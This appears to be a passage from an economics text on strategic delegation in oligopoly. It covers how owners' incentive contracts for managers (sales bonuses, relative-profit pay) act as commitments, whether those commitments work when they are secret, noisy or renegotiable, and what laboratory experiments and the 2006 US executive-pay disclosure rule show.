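Without special incentives, competition is fiercer when firms set prices than when they set output, because a price cut wins more customers. If A cuts its price by 1 and B's price stays the same, A sells two more units. If B instead keeps its output fixed, it has to lower its price too to sell that output. B then keeps some customers who would have switched to A, so A sells only 1.5 more units.

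Relative-profit contracts make managers who set prices less aggressive and managers who choose quantities more aggressive, until both kinds behave identically. Each owner is in effect choosing the most profitable point on the other manager's best-reply line. If owners can make their managers follow the same line in either kind of market, they face the same choice and reach the same outcome. A charge or bonus per unit can't make the lines match, because it shifts a line without changing its slope, so the two outcomes in that column of the table differ, though only slightly in this example.

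Miller and Pazgal also found that an owner's best choice of manager depends on whether the rival firm sets a price or a quantity, not on which of these the owner's own firm sets. The owner wants a softer manager if the rival sets a price, even if the owner's own firm sets a quantity, and a tougher one if the rival sets a quantity.

In the earlier market, where the price was 60 minus total output, two profit maximisers who set prices for identical goods would undercut each other until they earned nothing. Delbono and Lambertini (2020), in *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, point out that relative-profit contracts can prevent this, but contracts based on output or revenue can't. According to their formula, if the products were almost identical, relative-profit contracts would keep the price in that market close to 15, the same price they produced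 when the firms chose quantities.

The simple rule therefore still describes which way an owner wants to push a manager away from profit maximisation, but it is a poor guide to how competitive the market will be. Prices may be the same in an industry where firms pay managers to beat their rivals as in one where firms pay them partly for their rivals' success.

If owners have more control over their managers, the theory predicts very little. Suppose each owner in the coffee example could make the manager raise price by 0.6, instead of 0.25, for every 1 the rival added. With the right starting level, both firms would charge 5 and earn 35, and neither owner would want to change anything. To support a price closer to 6, each manager would have to match the other's price more closely. Miller and Pazgal showed that when owners can set both the slope and the level of a manager's response, any combination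 of positive prices and sales that fits demand can be an equilibrium, although some of these equilibria would need odd contracts. The definite predictions of the simpler models therefore come from restricting the contracts owners may write, as well as from the way firms compete.

Vroom (2006), in *Organizational Design and the Intensity of Rivalry*, found that quantity competition can become soft too. His firms choose relative-profit contracts and whether to split production and marketing into separate profit centres. In a split firm, production sells to marketing at more than cost, so marketing acts as if costs were higher and sells less. When the production departments have enough bargaining power, both firms can earn more than they would in ordinary quantity competition, although either device alone would tend to lower their profits. Two identical firms may even choose opposite designs,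 one split and aggressive and the other unified and soft, and together earn close to the maximum industry profit.

### Tough and soft commitments

In 1984 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole classified strategic commitments, including pay and investment, by whether they make the firm tougher or softer and whether the rival responds by doing the same or the opposite. Economists still use their names for the four resulting strategies.

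| | Strategic substitutes: the rival does the opposite | Strategic complements: the rival does the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The commitment would make the firm tougher** | Make it ("top dog") | Avoid it ("puppy dog") |
| **The commitment would make the firm softer** | Avoid it ("lean and hungry") | Make it ("fat cat") |

A sales bonus in the quantity game is a top-dog strategy, and a charge per unit in the price game is a fat-cat strategy. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* illustrates the names with the electronics company Philips, which had to decide in 1982 whether to build a compact-disc plant in the United States, with Sony as a possible competitor. As a top dog, Philips would build a big plant to keep Sony out, whereas as a fat cat it would build a small one so that Sony wouldn't feel threatened and respond with a big plant.

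The classification applies when the rival will stay in the market. A firm that wants to keep a rival out has reason to look tough, whichever column it is in. Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002), in *Game Theory and Industrial Organization*, note that the basic effects of entry deterrence don't depend on whether firms compete in prices or quantities. A soft commitment that raises a firm's profit against an existing competitor could also attract a new one.

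*Multimarket Oligopoly* showed that firms can belong in either column, whether they compete in prices or quantities. Quantities are usually strategic substitutes, but they can be strategic complements if, for example, a 1% price rise reduces demand by the same percentage at every price. A firm considering restraint would therefore learn more from how its rivals responded the last time it raised prices or cut output than from knowing which of the two they compete in.

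Governments face the same choice when they subsidise or tax exports. Bagwell and Wolinsky describe two countries that each have one firm selling to a third country. Each government wants to maximise its firm's profit before any tax or subsidy. If the firms choose quantities, both governments subsidise exports, which leaves both countries worse off. Both governments tax exports if the firms set prices, and both countries gain. The governments are solving the same problem as the owners, so with the demand from the two examples, the best subsidy is 12 per unit and the best tax is 0.55, the same as the owners' bonus and charge.

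Economists disagree about how seriously to take this reversal. Bagwell and Wolinsky describe a sceptical view, on which the quantity and price models are only parables about rivals who take each other into account. On this view, if such a fine detail changes the advice from a subsidy to a tax, neither recommendation is reliable. A less sceptical view is that the models fit different decisions. The quantity model describes investment in capacity and technology, which firms make early and can't easily reverse, and the price model describes how firms sell what they can already make.

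If the second view is right, the same firm might gain by being tough when it builds and soft when it sells. But its owner would need to know which decision a given commitment affects, and many commitments affect both. An owner who knows how rivals react can use the theory to choose between being tough and being soft, but the sceptics are right that it provides no general rule.

### Higher prices without an agreement

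Buyers lose more than the firms gain. In the coffee example, consumer surplus falls from 64 when both firms charge 4 to about 58.3 when they charge 4.36. Buyers lose 5.7 and the two firms together gain 2.6, so there is an overall loss of about 3, whereas the quantity game produced an overall gain. With relative-profit contracts, consumer surplus falls further, to 56.25.

Competition authorities have long worried about arrangements that raise prices without a secret deal. Van Damme and Hurkens mention an older literature that raised this concern about price leadership, in which one firm announces a price and others follow. Incentive contracts can raise prices more subtly, because each owner can write one without speaking to the other.

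Delbono and Lambertini argue that relative-profit contracts deserve the authorities' attention because, when an owner rewards a manager for the rival's profit, prices and profits are the same as if the firms were partly colluding or owned shares in each other. If both managers gave the rival's profit as much weight as their own, they would choose the fully collusive price of 6. But no owner acting alone would give the rival's profit that much weight. Against a rival with such a manager, A's owner would do best to have A charge 5, which would earn A 37.50 and the rival 33.

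Delbono and Lambertini also worked out how patient firms would have to be to reach the same prices without special contracts, by threatening to return to ordinary competition for good if anyone undercut. In the coffee example, a firm that undercut the price of 4.50 would gain 0.28 once and then lose 1.75 in every later period. The threat is enough if firms value next period's profit at 14% or more of today's. Most firms would easily meet that threshold, and at 53% they could sustain the full collusive price of 6. So where rivals meet repeatedly and can see each other's prices, the contracts may add little. They matter more where firms are too short-sighted for such threats to work.

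Collusion between the managers needn't help the owners. *Cooperation and Managerial Delegation in Duopoly Revisited* (2026) found that combining delegation with cooperation can lead to the same outcome as price competition with neither. This might happen if the two managers cooperate while the owners set sales bonuses separately. Without bonuses, the managers would charge 6. A bonus lowers a firm's own price by half the bonus and doesn't change the other firm's price, so the owners are in effect competing in prices again. Each offers a bonus of 4, and the price falls back to 4.

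Shareholders with stakes in several competing firms can also soften competition by giving managers weaker incentives. According to *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, strong incentives lead managers to cut costs, and lower costs lead to more output and lower prices. This can benefit someone who owns only that firm but harm someone who also owns part of its competitors. The paper finds that managers' wealth depends more on performance when a firm's largest shareholders don't have large stakes in its competitors.

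There is some direct evidence that firms adjust pay when the risk of an antitrust case changes. In *Motivating Collusion*, Ha, Ma and Žaldokas (2024) studied the US Justice Department's 2013 decision to close several regional offices, which weakened antitrust enforcement for nearby firms. These firms then tied executives' pay more closely to the performance of local rivals and made chief executives wait longer for awards to vest. Ha and colleagues interpret these changes as rewarding collusion.

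A contract that pays managers for beating rivals does not, however, show by itself whether a firm is competing hard or colluding. Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo, in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, found that firms are more likely to judge chief executives against other firms while they belong to an illegal cartel, and often stop soon after the authorities detect it. This is surprising, because such pay ought to make a firm more aggressive, which would undermine a cartel. They suggest that it normally tempts managers into costly attempts to damage their rivals, and that a cartel removes this danger. They found the usual link between this kind of pay and aggressive competition only among firms outside cartels.

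## Whether rivals can see the commitment and whether it binds

The results so far assume that rivals know a manager's contract before they act and that nobody changes it afterwards. Both are strong assumptions, because most contracts are private and the owner and manager can usually agree to change theirs.

### Secret contracts

In the quantity example, B shouldn't believe in a bonus it can't see, for the same reason it shouldn't believe A's bare promise to make 30 units. If B believes that A's manager gets a bonus of 15 per unit, B makes 15 units. A's owner can then secretly go back to rewarding the manager for profit alone, so that A makes 22.5 units and earns 506.25 instead of 450.

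Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, generalized the argument. B's output can't depend on a contract that B never sees, so A's owner has to treat that output as fixed. The owner therefore wants the most profitable reply to it, which a manager rewarded for profit will choose. B's owner reasons in the same way. Each firm then chooses its most profitable reply to the other's output, as it would if its owner ran it, and the only pair of outputs for which both do so is 20 and 20. In general, secret contracts leave the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, accept that this creates "severe difficulties" for the results of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas, because the managers in those models all choose at the same time.

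Secrecy isn't always bad for the owners. When both owners in the quantity game offer visible bonuses of 12, each firm earns 288. If the contracts were secret, A's owner could drop the bonus, have the manager make 18 units instead of 24, and earn 324. B's owner could do the same, and the bonuses would unravel until each firm earned 400. In the coffee example the unravelling hurts. An owner who secretly dropped the charge of 0.55 per unit would earn 33.47 instead of 33.32, so neither charge would survive, and both firms would be back at a price of 4 and a profit of 32. Owners who compete in prices should therefore welcome a rule that makes everyone's contracts public. Owners who compete in quantities should oppose one, although each would love to be the only one whose contract was visible. (Listed companies in the United States have to disclose a good deal about how they pay their top executives,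 so visibility is a less far-fetched assumption for them than for most firms.)

Katz's result requires everyone to know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing a manager, and that owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, owners include contract terms purely to motivate the manager or to share risk, and those terms can commit the firm as a side effect.

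Suppose that selling takes effort which A's owner can't monitor, and everyone in the industry knows that managers slack unless they get 6 for each unit sold. B can then expect that commission without seeing A's contract. A makes 24 units, B makes 18, and A earns 432 before paying for the effort. If effort didn't suffer, A's owner would gain by secretly dropping the commission, because a manager rewarded only for profit would make 21 units and earn the firm 441. The commission is therefore believable only if slacking would reduce A's profit by more than 9. A contract that shields a cautious manager from swings in cost could work similarly, since a manager who bears less of the cost has more reason to expand.

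### When secret delegation still works

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, described situations in which delegation helps even though outsiders cannot observe it. The benefit depends on whether the agent has incentives or fixed instructions, whether the parties may meet again, and how likely the other side is to find out about the delegation.

The quantity example illustrates the last of these. Suppose B's owner offers no bonus and B has an even chance of discovering A's contract before choosing its output. A's best bonus is then 6 per unit. A makes 24 units, and B makes 18 whether or not it has discovered the contract, because it correctly guesses the terms if it hasn't. A earns 432, which captures nearly two-thirds of the gain from a fully visible contract. If the chance of discovery is *q*, A makes 60/(3 − *q*) units, so its output rises smoothly from 20 when the contract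 is certain to stay secret to 30 when B is certain to see it. Partial visibility therefore helps A, provided that what B discovers is true.

Koçkesen and Ok found another way that a contract rivals can't see can help, in games where one side moves after the other. In their example, a proposer divides $6 and may keep either $5 or $1. The responder either accepts or refuses, and refusing leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money will accept $1, so the proposer keeps $5. But suppose the responder can hire an agent at a small cost. The proposer can see that there is an agent but can't see the contract. It might reward the agent for accepting any offer, or it might be a tough contract that rewards the agent only for refusing the low offer and accepting the high one. If the proposer thinks the chance of a tough contract is more than 80%, the proposer does better by offering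 $5.

The game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody because the proposer would expect any agent to accept a low offer. In the other, the responder hires a tough agent and collects $5 less the cost of hiring. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer's belief in the first equilibrium is unreasonable. Nobody would pay an agent to accept an offer they could have accepted themselves, so a proposer who unexpectedly meets an agent should conclude that the agent is tough.

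Katz's argument has less force here because the responder loses nothing from the tough contract when it works. In the quantity game, A's owner wants to abandon the bonus as soon as B has responded, since A is then producing more than its best reply. A responder whose agent receives the high offer has no such reason to abandon the contract, because the agent accepts the offer, as the responder would have. The contract would leave the responder worse off only after a low offer, which the proposer doesn't make.

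By the same reasoning, delegation can help a firm that moves second. When A committed to its output first, B could announce that it would make 20 units whatever A did, but A had no reason to believe it. Suppose B visibly hands the decision to a manager whose secret contract rewards only making 20 units. If A infers that the manager will make 20, it also makes 20, and B earns 400 instead of 225. B's owner wouldn't want to change the contract, since 20 is the best reply to 20. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that the leader in such a market has no reason to delegate and that the follower generally does.

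The argument that a secret contract can still commit a firm depends on several assumptions. The rival has to see that the firm has hired someone, hiring has to be cheap, only one side can delegate, and the contract has to stay fixed once the rival starts to move. The rival also has to read the hiring itself as a signal, which is difficult to apply to a large company. Its owners would employ a manager whether or not they had a rival, so the manager's existence reveals little about the contract. The theory also predicts much less if both sides can sign secret contracts. According to *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007), any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game can then occur, as long as it gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves.

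### An unreliable view of the rival

The even chance that B would discover A's commitment hurt A only slightly, because B never learned anything false. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that a first mover loses all of its advantage if there is even a slight chance that the rival sees its choice incorrectly.

To see why, suppose A can make either 30 or 20 units. B receives a report of A's choice that is right 99% of the time, and then makes either 15 or 20. If B is certain that A makes 30, it will dismiss a report of 20 as a mistake and still make 15. But if B makes 15 regardless of the report, A would rather make 20, which earns 500 instead of 450. So there is no equilibrium in which A is certain to make 30. If B is certain that A makes 20, it makes 20 regardless of the report. A's best reply is then 20, so neither firm wants to change. The same argument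 holds if the report is right 99.9% of the time.

This result is strange because a tiny flaw in B's information wipes out the whole advantage. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) argues in reply that the result depends on considering only pure strategies, in which nobody chooses at random. If A occasionally makes 20 units, a report of 20 may well be true, so B has a reason to take it seriously. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium in mixed, or random, strategies that is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

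In this equilibrium of the example with 1% errors, A makes 30 units 99% of the time. B always makes 15 after a report of 30. After a report of 20, it makes 15 about 49% of the time and 20 otherwise, which leaves A indifferent between its two choices. A earns about 449 on average, compared with 450 when B sees A's choice perfectly. If 10% of reports are wrong, A still earns 440. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found something similar with more leaders and followers. Except in special cases, equilibria with a little noise come close to at least one of the outcomes that subgame perfection allows without noise.

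The equilibrium in which both firms make 20 still exists, though, so it matters which equilibrium people would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection favours the one close to Stackelberg. Schlag (2001) examined a wide range of processes by which players might learn or evolve, and almost all of them allowed the outcome without a first-mover advantage.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with students in Berlin, who played a game much like this one for money. Each of three groups had 20 pairs, with new partners every round. In the group with 1% errors, 13 of the 20 first movers chose the leader's action in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. With 10% errors, the number rose from 7 to 14. Another group played ten rounds with 10% errors, and the number rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. The second movers didn't follow Bagwell's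 logic. They mostly took the report at face value, and refused to give way in only 16 of the 212 cases where it showed the leader's action, so first movers learned that committing earned them more. Huck and Müller caution that with more than two actions available, play might settle somewhere between the two predictions, but they think it very unlikely that a first mover would lose the whole advantage.

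This makes noise look like a smaller problem for real firms than Bagwell's theorem suggests, but rivals' reluctance to look may be a bigger one. *The Fragility of Commitment* studies followers who can see the leader's action if they pay a small cost. A follower who is sure of what the leader has done won't pay to check, so the leader has no reason to keep the commitment. In standard quantity and price games, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower couldn't see anything. The result also covers indirect commitments like those in *Multimarket Oligopoly*. Allowing for players who make mistakes restores the value of commitment, as it seemed to do in Berlin. Still, a firm that wants rivals to react to its contract would be wise to publish it so they don't have to investigate.

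*Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) shows that mixed strategies can also fail when the leader must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price. The leader will randomize only if it is exactly indifferent between two actions, and a supplier who wants the sale can break that indifference by slightly lowering its price. In these games, when the noise is small, no mixed equilibrium comes close to the outcome that would occur if followers observed the leader's action perfectly.

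### Contracts that the parties can rewrite

A contract that everyone has seen still fails if its parties can privately replace it. In Schelling's house example, the seller had to pay the third party to cancel the bet, but in the quantity game no such payment is needed. Once A's owner has published the bonus of 15 and B has made 15 units, A's owner and manager can cancel the contract and share an extra 56.25.

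Secret renegotiation is just as damaging to a firm that moves second. Suppose B's manager has a contract to make 20 units whatever happens, and A makes 30. B then earns more by cutting back to 15, so its owner and manager will agree to do that. A foresees this and makes 30. In *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) make the general point that if owner and agent can renegotiate at any moment without friction, the agent will always end up doing what the owner would have done, and delegation has no effect.

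A cost of renegotiating can restore the commitment if it exceeds what the parties would gain by undoing the contract. That gain is often much smaller than the value of the commitment, so the cost needn't be large. The table shows the gain and the commitment's value for A when B maximises profit.

| A's committed output | B makes | A's gain over ordinary competition | A's further gain from secretly undoing it |
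|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 19.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| 24 | 18 | 32 | 9 |
| 27 | 16.5 | 45.5 | 27.6 |
| 30 | 15 | 50 | 56.25 |

If breaking the contract cost A slightly more than 9, A could commit to 24 units and keep nearly two-thirds of the full Stackelberg gain. Raising the commitment from 27 to 30 units adds 4.5 to A's profit but doubles the cost of breach needed to hold A to its word. An owner with only weak means of binding the firm should therefore make a modest commitment, since rivals won't believe an ambitious one.

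Private information also complicates delegation. Gerratana and Koçkesen consider an owner who can't see what the other side has done and has to rely on the agent. In their bargaining game, accepting a low offer gives the responding side $1, and accepting a high offer gives it $2. The agent keeps this money but must pay the owner $2 after accepting an offer and 50 cents after refusing one. If the offer is high, the agent accepts and breaks even. If it is low, the agent refuses, because accepting would lose $1 and refusing loses only 50 cents. The proposer expects this and makes the high offer.

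After a low offer, the owner and agent would both gain from a new deal in which the agent accepts the offer and pays the owner, say, 80 cents. But the agent would want the same discount after a high offer. The owner can't tell which offer came in, believes it was the high one, and insists on the $2, so the original contract stands.

The commitment doesn't always survive renegotiation, as Gerratana and Koçkesen show with a second, similar-looking game. The proposing side chooses between two plans, and each side earns something only if the agent picks the same plan. The owner's favourite plan is worth $2 to the owner's side, and the other is worth $1. To make the agent stick to the favourite whatever the proposer does, the contract has to charge the agent $2 for choosing it and at least $3 for choosing the other. If the proposer chooses the other plan, the agent stands to lose $2. The agent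 can then offer the owner a flat $2.50 for the freedom to choose, pick the matching plan, and lose only $1.50. Whatever the proposer did, the owner does better with $2.50 than with $2 and accepts, so the commitment collapses. The owner's suspicion protects a contract when the agent has to ask for a concession, but not when the agent can offer to pay more.

Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a 1988 model by Mathias Dewatripont in which a firm signs a public contract with its union to discourage an entrant. The firm learns something privately before the union proposes new terms, and the original contract can still keep the entrant out. Their *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* shows how much of such a threat survives renegotiation. In its example, an entrant gains 2 if the incumbent accommodates it and loses 1 if the incumbent fights. The incumbent has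 promised to pay an outside party if it ever accommodates, which makes fighting cheaper than accommodating. If the contract can't be renegotiated, the entrant stays out. If it can, an incumbent with high costs, which suffers more in a fight, always accommodates. A low-cost incumbent may still fight, but even then the entrant stays out only if it thinks the incumbent is more than two-thirds likely to have low costs.

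Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, asked whether announcing a contract can matter when both firms have managers who choose at the same time and each owner and manager can always rewrite their contract in secret. They found that it can if the managers have private information. Whether it does depends on whether the managers' actions are strategic complements or substitutes, and on whether a rival's action directly helps or harms the owner. Surprisingly, renegotiation is essential to the effect in their model. An announced contract that is later replaced can still matter because it determines what the manager could insist on if the talks failed.

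### A test for a proposed commitment

These results suggest asking who can see a commitment meant to change rivals' behaviour, who can undo it, at what cost, and how soon.

The rivals whose behaviour the commitment is meant to change must be able to see it before they act. They should be able to check it with little effort or expense, or they may not bother. An occasional misreading probably does little harm. The commitment can sometimes work even if rivals can't see its terms, if they know that every firm in the industry needs similar ones, or if the commitment is a threat the firm never expects to carry out. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (2014) shows that where each side's rule can depend on its opponent's, seeing only which broad class the opponent's rule belongs to may be enough.

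A commitment that the owner can cancel alone is only a statement of intent. One that the owner and manager can cancel together is hardly better, since they share the gain from cancelling. A commitment is stronger if cancelling it requires the consent of someone who would lose by the cancellation, or who can't tell whether the reason given for it is true. Schelling's third party was a poor safeguard against cancellation, since he could only gain by releasing the buyer for a fee.

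A commitment binds only if undoing it would cost more than the firm would gain by changing its mind after rivals have responded, when the temptation is greatest. In the table, a penalty of 20 would make the commitment to 24 units believable but leave the commitment to 30 worthless, even though the larger one would be worth more if rivals believed it.

A contract that can be changed may still work as a commitment if changing it takes longer than the rival's decision lasts. If B fixes its output for a year and A needs eighteen months to change its manager's contract, B can treat the contract as permanent for this year's decision, but not if A needs only a week. In Schelling's example, a board of directors could not meet for several months. That delay gave it a strong commitment when buying a house, but would have given it almost none against a rival building a factory.

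## What experiments and executive pay show

A sales bonus raises a firm's profit only if the manager who receives it expands output and the rival's manager then cuts back. Laboratory experiments can test both steps because the experimenters write the contracts and see every decision. Studies of executive pay are much less controlled, but they show what boards do when real money is at stake.

### Managers who refused to cut back

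Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested the quantity game with the numbers from the earlier example, including the bonus of 12 per unit. Each of 72 students in Berlin played an owner or a manager for 15 rounds. In each round, the two owners in a market each chose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one with the bonus. The managers saw both owners' choices and then each chose to produce 16, 20, 24 or 28 units.

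The experiment had three groups. In the first, the same two firms met throughout and managers chose output four times a year. In the second, firms had a new rival each year and managers still chose four times. Huck and colleagues had expected the theory to do well in the second group. When it failed there, they added a third, in which firms had a new rival each year and managers chose only once, to give the theory the best possible chance.

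| | Same rival, four decisions a year | New rivals, four decisions a year | New rivals, one decision a year | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' choices that were for the bonus | 17.8% | 16.1% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Output per firm when neither manager has a bonus | 18.7 | 18.5 | 21.1 | 20 |
| Output of a manager who alone has a bonus | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 | 28 |
| Output of that manager's rival | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 | 16 |

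Owners rarely offered the bonus, even with experience. In the group with new rivals and four decisions a year, none of the 12 owners offered it in the last five years.

The owners were right not to offer the bonus. In theory, an owner who offers it when the other does not earns 450, and the other earns 260. With the same rival throughout, they actually averaged 293 and 272, while two owners who both left the bonus out earned roughly 420 each. Given how managers actually behaved in all three groups, an owner earned more with the profit contract whatever the other owner did, so the owners no longer faced a dilemma.

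The bonus failed mainly because the rival's manager didn't cut output. In both groups with four decisions a year, managers without a bonus produced more when the other manager had one than when neither did. They also lost little by refusing to cut back. The payment tables in a working-paper version, Huck, Müller and Normann's *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), show that a manager facing 28 units could produce 20 instead of 16 and lose only 2 points out of 33. The other manager would lose 12 points out of 67, and that manager's owner 100 out of 450. Huck and colleagues attributed the behaviour to a dislike of earning less than the other person. Managers with the bonus were timid, producing less than the predicted 28 units.

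Ordinary cooperation between owners explains only part of this. In earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments that Huck and colleagues cite, about 22% of choices were cooperative when partners changed and 52% when they stayed the same. Cooperation also usually fades with repetition. In their own experiment, owners chose the profit contract more than two-thirds of the time in every group, and in two groups they chose it more often as the years went on.

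The experiment, however, let owners offer only a bonus of 12 or none, and a smaller bonus might have provoked less retaliation. Managers could choose from only four outputs. Against a rival making 24 units, the best of these was 20, but a manager free to choose any number would have made 18. Some apparent refusals were therefore sensible replies to a rival who hadn't expanded as far as predicted. Huck and colleagues suggest that the theory might predict behavior better when firms have different costs, because managers would then have to accept some inequality anyway.

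### Experiments with a wider choice of contracts

In *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzis and colleagues (2016) gave 144 Spanish students much more freedom. Owners could reward a mix of profit and either revenue or the difference between the firm's profit and its rival's, and could set the weights to two decimal places. Managers could produce any whole number of units up to 500. Each owner kept the same manager for 50 periods and faced a randomly chosen rival in each period.

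Owners chose the relative-profit contract 72% of the time, and the share rose from under 40% in the first period to nearly 90% in the last. This agrees with the theory, in which relative profit beats a sales bonus. Only 4 to 6% of contracts rewarded profit alone, which Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues call a sharp contrast with the Berlin results. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds because the pure profit contract was one of only two options in Berlin, while owners in Spain had to pick a weight of exactly 1 from 101 possible values.

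The managers' choices are harder to reconcile with the theory. When both owners used relative-profit contracts, each manager was predicted to make 300 units, leaving a margin of 200 over cost. They made about 359 each, which left a margin of about 82. Profits were 59% lower than predicted.

Managers produced less when their pay depended more on their own firm's profit. But Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no clear sign that managers responded to the rival's contract, and the estimated effect was the opposite of what the theory predicts. Owners chose the contracts that the theory recommends even though the reaction that should make those contracts profitable did not clearly appear. Perhaps owners liked the idea of paying someone to beat the other firm.

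Neither experiment covered strategic complements, where in theory owners should make their managers softer. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, tested both cases with 180 participants in the Netherlands. They used no business language. Each "principal" based her agent's pay on a weighted sum of her own earnings and the other principal's. She chose a weight between 0 and 2 for her own earnings, and the two weights summed to 1. At a weight of 1, the agent's pay depended only on his own principal's earnings. Above 1, it also rose when the other principal earned less, and below 1, it rose when she earned more.

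| | Predicted weight | Average weight chosen | Predicted earnings | Actual earnings | Predicted earnings with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic substitutes | 1.4 | 1.38 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Strategic complements | 0.6 | 1.19 | 67.2 | 44.6 | 44.4 |

With substitutes, the average weight was almost exactly as predicted. With complements, principals made their agents more competitive when they should have made them more cooperative, and they missed nearly all of the gain the theory predicted. The weights still differed in the expected direction, with about 74% above 1 for substitutes and about 60% for complements.

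Potters and Yang think the agents' behavior explains the failure. With complements, agents cooperated more than their pay gave them reason to, as people often do in price-setting experiments. A principal whose agent already cooperates has little reason to pay for more cooperation. Potters and Yang calculated that the equilibrium weights for principals who correctly anticipated the agents' actual behavior would be 1.10 with complements and 1.16 with substitutes.

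That calculation also makes the success with substitutes look less impressive. Principals chose 1.38, which is close to the textbook answer but more aggressive than the 1.16 that their agents' actual behaviour justified. They earned less than they would have in the predicted equilibrium with undistorted pay.

The rival again reacted less than predicted. Potters and Yang's formula implies that, near the predicted equilibrium with substitutes, raising one principal's weight by 0.1 should raise her own agent's choice by about 0.12 and lower the other agent's by about 0.036. In the experiment, they estimated a rise of 0.14 and a fall of 0.011. Agents responded to their own pay roughly as predicted, but gave way to the other side less than a third as much as they should have.

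### What a weak reaction does to the value of a commitment

In the quantity example, B cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit A makes. The table shows what A should commit to if B starts at 20 units but reacts differently to A's extra output.

| B's reaction to each extra unit from A | A's best output | A's profit | Gain over 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts half a unit | 30 | 450 | 50 |
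| Cuts a quarter of a unit | 23.3 | 408 | 8 |
| Doesn't react | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Adds a quarter of a unit | 18 | 405 | 5 |

If the rival cuts back half as much as predicted, A keeps only a sixth of the gain. A small cutback leaves A little better off than none at all, and any cost of setting up the commitment could easily use up the remaining 8.

In the bottom row, the rival retaliates, and A does best by holding back, even though the firms compete in quantities. Huck and colleagues mention earlier experiments that found such retaliation. One firm visibly chose its output first, and the follower sometimes produced more when the leader did.

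Practice may bring people's behaviour closer to the theory. According to Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, Du, Heywood and Ye (2013) found partial support for the theory in a market where one owner wanted profit and the other wanted to maximise social welfare, but only when owners had first trained with robot managers. Because the robots replied as programmed, owners would have learned what a bonus can achieve when nobody acts out of resentment.

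The subjects in these experiments were students playing for small sums. Managers of real companies have more at stake, and shareholders may dismiss them for sacrificing profit out of spite, so they might give way more readily than the students did. But managers also face the same rivals for years, so they could benefit from a reputation for refusing to give way. The experiments can't show which of these effects matters more.

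### The 2006 disclosure rule

Early studies of executive pay looked for correlations between contracts and the type of competition. According to Potters and Yang's summary, Kedia (2006) found that pay depended more on sales and less on profit in industries with strategic substitutes. Aggarwal and Samwick (1999) found that managers' bonuses moved more closely with rivals' performance in more competitive industries. This fits the idea that owners reward managers for rivals' success to soften competition. But industries differ in many ways, so neither correlation shows why owners chose those contracts.

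A change in US law provided a better test. In 2006 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, began requiring listed companies to explain which measures and targets determined their top executives' pay. Few companies had published these details voluntarily, and research on 1993 to 2003 had found that companies often departed from the plans they announced. If Katz was right that a contract can't influence rivals who don't see it, the rule should have made paying executives for revenue more attractive to large firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Because the regulator intended the rule to inform investors rather than to influence competition, it was close to an outside shock.

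*Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021) found that, after the disclosure rule, firms with large market shares that compete on quantity began tying their chief executives' pay partly to revenue. At the same time, spending on production rose and margins fell, as one would expect if owners were caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

The thesis behind that article, Bloomfield's *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (2018), gives more detailed figures for 866 firms between 2002 and 2009. In quantity-setting industries, more than 15% of firms with above-median market shares first adopted revenue pay in their first year under the rule, compared with fewer than 7% of the other firms.

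The timing is the most persuasive evidence. Firms whose financial year ended in December had to comply for 2006, and most others for 2007. Among large firms that compete on quantity, the share using revenue-based pay rose by about 10 percentage points in 2006 for those with December year-ends, and by about 12 points a year later for the rest. A general fashion for revenue-based pay would probably have reached both groups at once. Bloomfield found no similar rise in industries where firms compete on price.

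The thesis also looks at what firms did afterwards. Production costs, measured relative to a firm's assets, were about 5% higher once its chief executive had revenue pay. This was true in both types of industry and both before and after the rule, so executives seem to respond to their own pay whether or not rivals can see it. (They certainly care about the targets. Executives were about ten times as likely to just reach a revenue target as to just miss it.)

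Disclosure did matter for rivals. In quantity-setting industries, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of rivals with disclosed revenue pay (about six percentage points, weighted by rivals' size) was associated with a 2.6% fall in a firm's own production costs. Rivals' undisclosed revenue pay had no such association. If the same relationship held at higher shares, a firm whose rivals all adopted disclosed revenue pay would cut production by a third or more. The theory predicts cuts of similar size. In the example with a bonus of 12, a firm without a bonus would cut output by 20% against one rival and by 40% against two.

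This is the best evidence from real markets that rivals cut production, and it is more encouraging for the theory than the laboratory results. But it relies on extrapolating far beyond small differences, and firms chose their pay schemes for reasons that may also have affected their rivals' production. Bloomfield calls the estimates suggestive and doesn't present them as proof of causation.

### Which firms compete in quantities?

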